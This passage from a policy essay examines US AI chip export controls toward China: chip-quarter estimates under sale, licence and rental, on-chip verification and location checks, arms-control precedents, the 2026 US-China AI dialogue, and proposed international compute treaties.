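where n is the number of deliveries and the life of a chip is in quarters. In chip-quarters (one chip running for one quarter), China gets 1.9 million while the breach is secret and another 10.5 million afterwards. Better inspection would help surprisingly little. If the United States caught the breach at once, China would still get 9.2 million chip-quarters from the chips it already had.

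Cutting off chip deliveries as punishment also does little harm at first. In the year after the cut-off, China still runs a million imported chips, compared with 1.1 to 1.4 million if deliveries had continued. It loses about a fifth of the imported compute it expected.

An export licence that Washington renews each quarter has the same weakness as a sale, because it covers only shipments and not the use of chips already delivered. An operating licence would control use through a lock that stops the chip from working unless the supplier renews its permission. China could also rent the same chips in data centres abroad, whose operators would cut off its access if inspectors found a breach.

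| Arrangement | Used before detection | Used after detection | Total after the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale | 1.9 | 10.5 | 12.4 |
| Operating licence, renewed each quarter | 1.9 | up to 1.0 | up to 2.9 |
| Rental in monitored data centres | 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 |

(Millions of chip-quarters.)

The figure for operating licences assumes the lock holds. If China had a 30% chance of defeating it, the expected total would be about 5.8 million. Rental should also shorten the delay before detection, because the operator already records which chips each customer uses and how much power those chips draw. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites software that recognised AI training from such signals with 95% accuracy. Nobody has systematically tested that software against a customer who disguises the work.

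China, unlike Washington, would do better with buying chips than renting them, because Washington could cut off rented chips for reasons unrelated to the deal. The November 2026 rule restricted this kind of rental. Selling half the chips and renting out the rest would share the risk. China would still get about 7.2 million chip-quarters after breaking the limit, and it would keep half the chips if Washington broke the deal.

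In one respect, the example overstates what China keeps, because old chips lose relative value quickly. A million H200s would have been about 5% of the world's AI compute in spring 2026. If the world's stock grew 2.5 times a year, they would be 2% of it after one year and 0.8% after two. Counting chip-quarters therefore understates the damage from cutting off new chips, provided that leading models keep requiring more compute.

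An immediate cut-off has its own drawback, because the other side may drop its restraint when supplies stop. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year and two power reactors, whose key nuclear parts were to arrive only after inspectors had cleared its past record. Unlike chips, fuel oil gives no lasting benefit, because the buyer burns it. In November 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, the consortium that supplied the oil stopped the shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and restarted its reactor early the next year, ending the freeze.

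Beijing may also not want what Washington is willing to sell. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after Shenzhen that there had been "a paucity of orders" for the H200 while China built up its own chips, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. But Chinese officials, not companies, had held back the purchases, so a deal would have to appeal to officials. Memory and chipmaking machines might appeal to them, but the machines would be even harder to take back than chips because engineers keep what they learn from them. A supplier could still withhold spare parts and servicing.

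Trump seems to be offering China less. KJZZ reports that on 20 November he said he wanted only "older chips" sold to China and would accept selling none, though China would then make its own.

### Counting chips and inspecting them

An agreement to cap training runs needs a way to catch cheating, and compute is much easier to inspect than software. A large training run takes a building full of chips and a great deal of electricity. Belfield argues that the supply chain for advanced chips is even more concentrated than the one for nuclear materials. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers, while many steps in making an AI chip depend on one to three companies.

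He proposes building on this in stages. Manufacturers would register each advanced chip under a unique number, owners would record every transfer, and auditors would visit data centres at random to check that the chips were still there. The November 2026 rule already requires some of these records, in monthly reports from exporters who use its country exemption. That is an argument for the controls, because an inspection system would need such records anyway.

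A large amount of compute is already outside any register. In ChinaTalk's spring 2026 count, Chinese-made and smuggled chips made up about 48% of the compute available to Chinese companies. The low and high ends of its estimate differ by enough compute for thirty clusters of 100,000 H100s, each big enough for the largest American training runs at the end of 2025. A treaty that relied on such estimates could not rule out a large secret project.

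Rented chips are the part of Chinese compute that Americans can watch most easily, because foreign operators run them. The November rule discourages Chinese companies from renting and pushes them towards chips in China. The controls have probably also made inspection harder by helping Huawei find customers, although Beijing's own policies have also brought Huawei many customers.

Outside researchers already publish estimates of Huawei's chip output, and China's chip industry is concentrated in a few firms, so its government could tell inspectors exactly what they produce. But an agreement to restrain AI would require access to the factories, and Beijing is less likely to grant it to a government that is using export controls to try to stop those factories from growing.

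Engineers have proposed putting some of the inspection inside the chip. Ansari reviewed 20 such mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. One design scatters thousands of small security circuits across a chip, each holding an allowance that runs down as the chip calculates. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would take up about 0.5% of the transistors on an H100. Another design routes all data through a separate guard processor in a sealed case. The H100 already counts its own operations, but Nvidia built those counters to help engineers find faults, and Ansari thinks they would be the weakest protection against someone determined to cheat.

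Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop metering of this kind, and that it would take four more years for enough chips to carry it. If work began in early 2027, inspectors could start relying on it between mid-2032 and early 2035. In Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario, Huawei's output grows many times over by 2030. The firms that control today's supply might therefore finish the meters after China had stopped needing their chips.

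Ansari suggests a lower standard, under which inspectors could detect tampering with a chip even if the design could not prevent it. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses seals in a similar way. Chips that meet this standard would be easier to build, but inspectors would have to be on site.

Location checks are simpler. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore receives the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending the question, the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. That rules out Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres away. The check does not show what the chip is computing.

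China has treated location features as surveillance, most openly in its dispute with Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, and American conduct has given it some grounds for doing so. *Intertwined economies, diverging systems* (Chaisse, 2025), an opinion article in the state-run China Daily, cites a Reuters report that American authorities had hidden trackers in shipments of advanced chips at high risk of illegal diversion to China. The trackers were a law enforcement measure against smugglers, but Chinese officials asked to accept trackers as part of a treaty will have already seen them used to enforce an embargo.

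Technical design can meet some of the objection. Engineers in both countries could inspect open-source security code, and a chip can prove that it has stayed within its allowance without revealing its data. An off-switch is harder to design, because if a chip needs permission from both governments, either can shut it down, and if it needs permission from only one, China can approve its own chips and the limit has no effect. If an international agency could also grant permission, and a chip needed permission from any two of the three, neither government could approve or shut down a chip alone, but both would have to trust the agency.

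### Pressure, preconditions and suspicion

Pressure has sometimes led to arms control. In 1979 NATO decided to station new American missiles in Western Europe and offered to reconsider if the Soviet Union gave up its own. Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983, when the first missiles arrived. They returned in 1985, and a 1987 treaty eliminated both sides' missiles. This gives some support to the view that the controls will get Beijing to negotiate, although Gorbachev's rise to power also mattered.

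NATO, however, had stated its terms at the start, whereas the chip rules include none and so give Beijing no particular reason to prefer restraint to building its own chips. Washington could change this by, for example, offering to ease the memory controls once China admitted inspectors. The controls would then be coercion in the sense used earlier.

Beijing has made its objection to the controls part of its position on AI governance. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposes technological monopolies and unilateral measures that disrupt the AI supply chain. On 1 December 2026 the Commerce Ministry said that the rules on rented chips interfered with China's normal cooperation with other countries, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. So far Beijing has not refused to discuss AI until Washington lifts the controls. It did, however, suspend talks on nuclear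 arms control in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan.

Suspicion of safety proposals may hinder agreements more than formal preconditions do, because some Americans argue both for denying China advanced AI and for restraining AI development. For example, a Chinese reader could find a plan to keep the strongest AI from China in one of Amodei's essays and a call for international cooperation in another, and reasonably ask which he would give up if they conflicted. A freeze would increase the suspicion, because if both countries stopped adding compute now, the United States would keep an advantage of at least five to one.

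Resentment of that kind has a precedent. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five it allowed Britain or the United States. Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. An equal ceiling on the largest training run would be easier for China to accept, but it would restrict the leading country more.

Not everyone shares this suspicion. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, one of China's most eminent computer scientists, signed a statement with Western researchers in Beijing that set red lines for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Scientists who share a concern can keep a proposal under discussion, but governments decide whether to accept inspectors.

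### The talks, from Geneva to Shenzhen

The US and Chinese governments first met specifically about AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials said beforehand that they would not negotiate over their technology restrictions, but the Chinese delegation objected to them anyway. The US government said it had raised China's misuse of AI. The two governments issued no joint statement and held no second round. However, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that November that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting.

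The Trump administration restarted talks in September 2026, this time through trade channels. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports the Commerce Ministry's statement that the meeting was part of the eighth round of trade consultations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led it. Trump and Xi then agreed at the White House to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the Americans call it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and that it will next meet in November. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese press kept writing about an "AI dialogue".

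On 10 November, Bessent said the United States wanted the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The Chinese agenda overlapped with the American one. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a preview from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, drew on people close to the negotiations. It predicted that the governments would discuss a common scale for classifying risks, including what counts as a severe loss of control, and then which incidents each must report, how quickly, and what happens if it does not. It also called for more countries to be involved, and did not list chip controls as a topic.

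The rule on rented chips took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Straits Times reports that Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose departments had helped draft the rule, sat beside Trump. Afterwards Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI. He added that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

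Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this. Neither government has explained which operations count as major or how anyone would check. These questions matter because on 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced plans for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American armed forces' use of AI and drones.

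The Chinese account is broader and vaguer, with both sides pledging more cooperation on AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's version, in which Xi said that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". This wording presents human control as something Xi urged on Trump, and HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*, a Romanian report on the same Chinese statement, also attributes the passage to Xi alone. The American government had published no written account by the day after the meeting. The two governments' accounts overlap on human control in general, but only Bessent's description extends it to a limit on military AI.

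The Chinese statement does not mention chip controls, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Xi was probably referring to them when he spoke of managing disagreements. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists them among the disputes the summit left unsettled. The leaders may have discussed the controls in private, but the public evidence suggests they were not part of the AI talks. Bessent defended the separation, telling CNBC that the race for AI and the understanding on military decisions were "two very different" matters.

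The fact that the talks have continued is evidence against the claim that the controls make dialogue on AI impossible. Beijing kept the Shenzhen meeting friendly three days after a serious new restriction, though it had a ready excuse not to. But China has had to concede very little in the talks. It has accepted no inspection and no limit on its models, and its willingness to discuss incident reports does not show that it would let foreigners count its chips. Beijing also had reasons unrelated to AI to keep talking, above all the trade truce. AsiaOne quotes Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, as saying that the Chinese had learned to keep their side of a promise "step by step" rather than all at once.

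The next dialogue was scheduled for 27 November, according to United Daily News, and on 24 November the Chinese business magazine Caixin still described it as due that month. No public account of its results seems to have appeared by early December. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia. The truce runs out less than a month later.

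### Treaties with the controls and without them

Treaty proposals differ in what they would do with the controls. Under O'Keefe's proposal, members would keep the controls on non-members. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would allow chip exports to any state if an international agency certifies how it regulates advanced AI. Ansari's survey includes a "Global Compute Pause Button", proposed by Ramiah and co-authors, which would build limits on computation into chips and register the chips.

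Others would include China from the start. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional safety treaty with mutual verification. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that caps training runs and gathers AI chips into monitored sites. Export controls between members would lose most of their purpose, since inspectors could see where the chips were.

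In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters, and warned that AI could become limited to a few countries and companies.

| Proposal | What happens to the controls | Answer to China's objection that a rival would run the regime |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | Members use them against outsiders | Shared benefits, but the United States and its allies set the terms |
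| Secure Chips Agreement | They become an import condition open to every state | An agency certifies states, though American allies still supply the chips |
| Global Compute Pause Button | Limits move into the chip | Depends on who holds the keys |
| Treaty led by the United States and China | They lose most of their purpose between members | China helps to write the rules and inspects American sites too |
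| World AI Cooperation Organization | China would like to see them go | China is the host, so the objection passes to Washington |

Belfield's proposal depends on the United States allowing chip exports once an agency certifies China, which Washington could still refuse to do. His plan for a joint AI project among the United States and its allies also leaves agreements with adversaries to the last stage, when the founders would already have settled the rules.

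A treaty led by both countries would best address China's objection, but it would require the most from the United States, which would have to open its data centres to Chinese inspectors and accept the same ceiling as a rival with a fifth of its compute. It would also need the strongest verification, and Ansari finds that adequate mechanisms do not exist.

More modest agreements would not require the United States or China to reveal how many chips it has. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Each government could impose these duties on its own companies and compare results with the other, and the export controls could stay in place. But such an agreement would not help either government detect a project that the other wanted to hide.

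China's history with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests how it might treat an AI agreement that depends on controlling chips. In the 1960s it denounced the treaty as a scheme by the two superpowers to keep a nuclear monopoly. It joined in 1992, long after it had built its own weapons, and the treaty let it keep them. If China follows the same path with AI, it will sign once it has a large chip industry of its own. By then, an agreement that relied on China's need for foreign chips would have lost its main means of verification, and the United States would have little left to offer.
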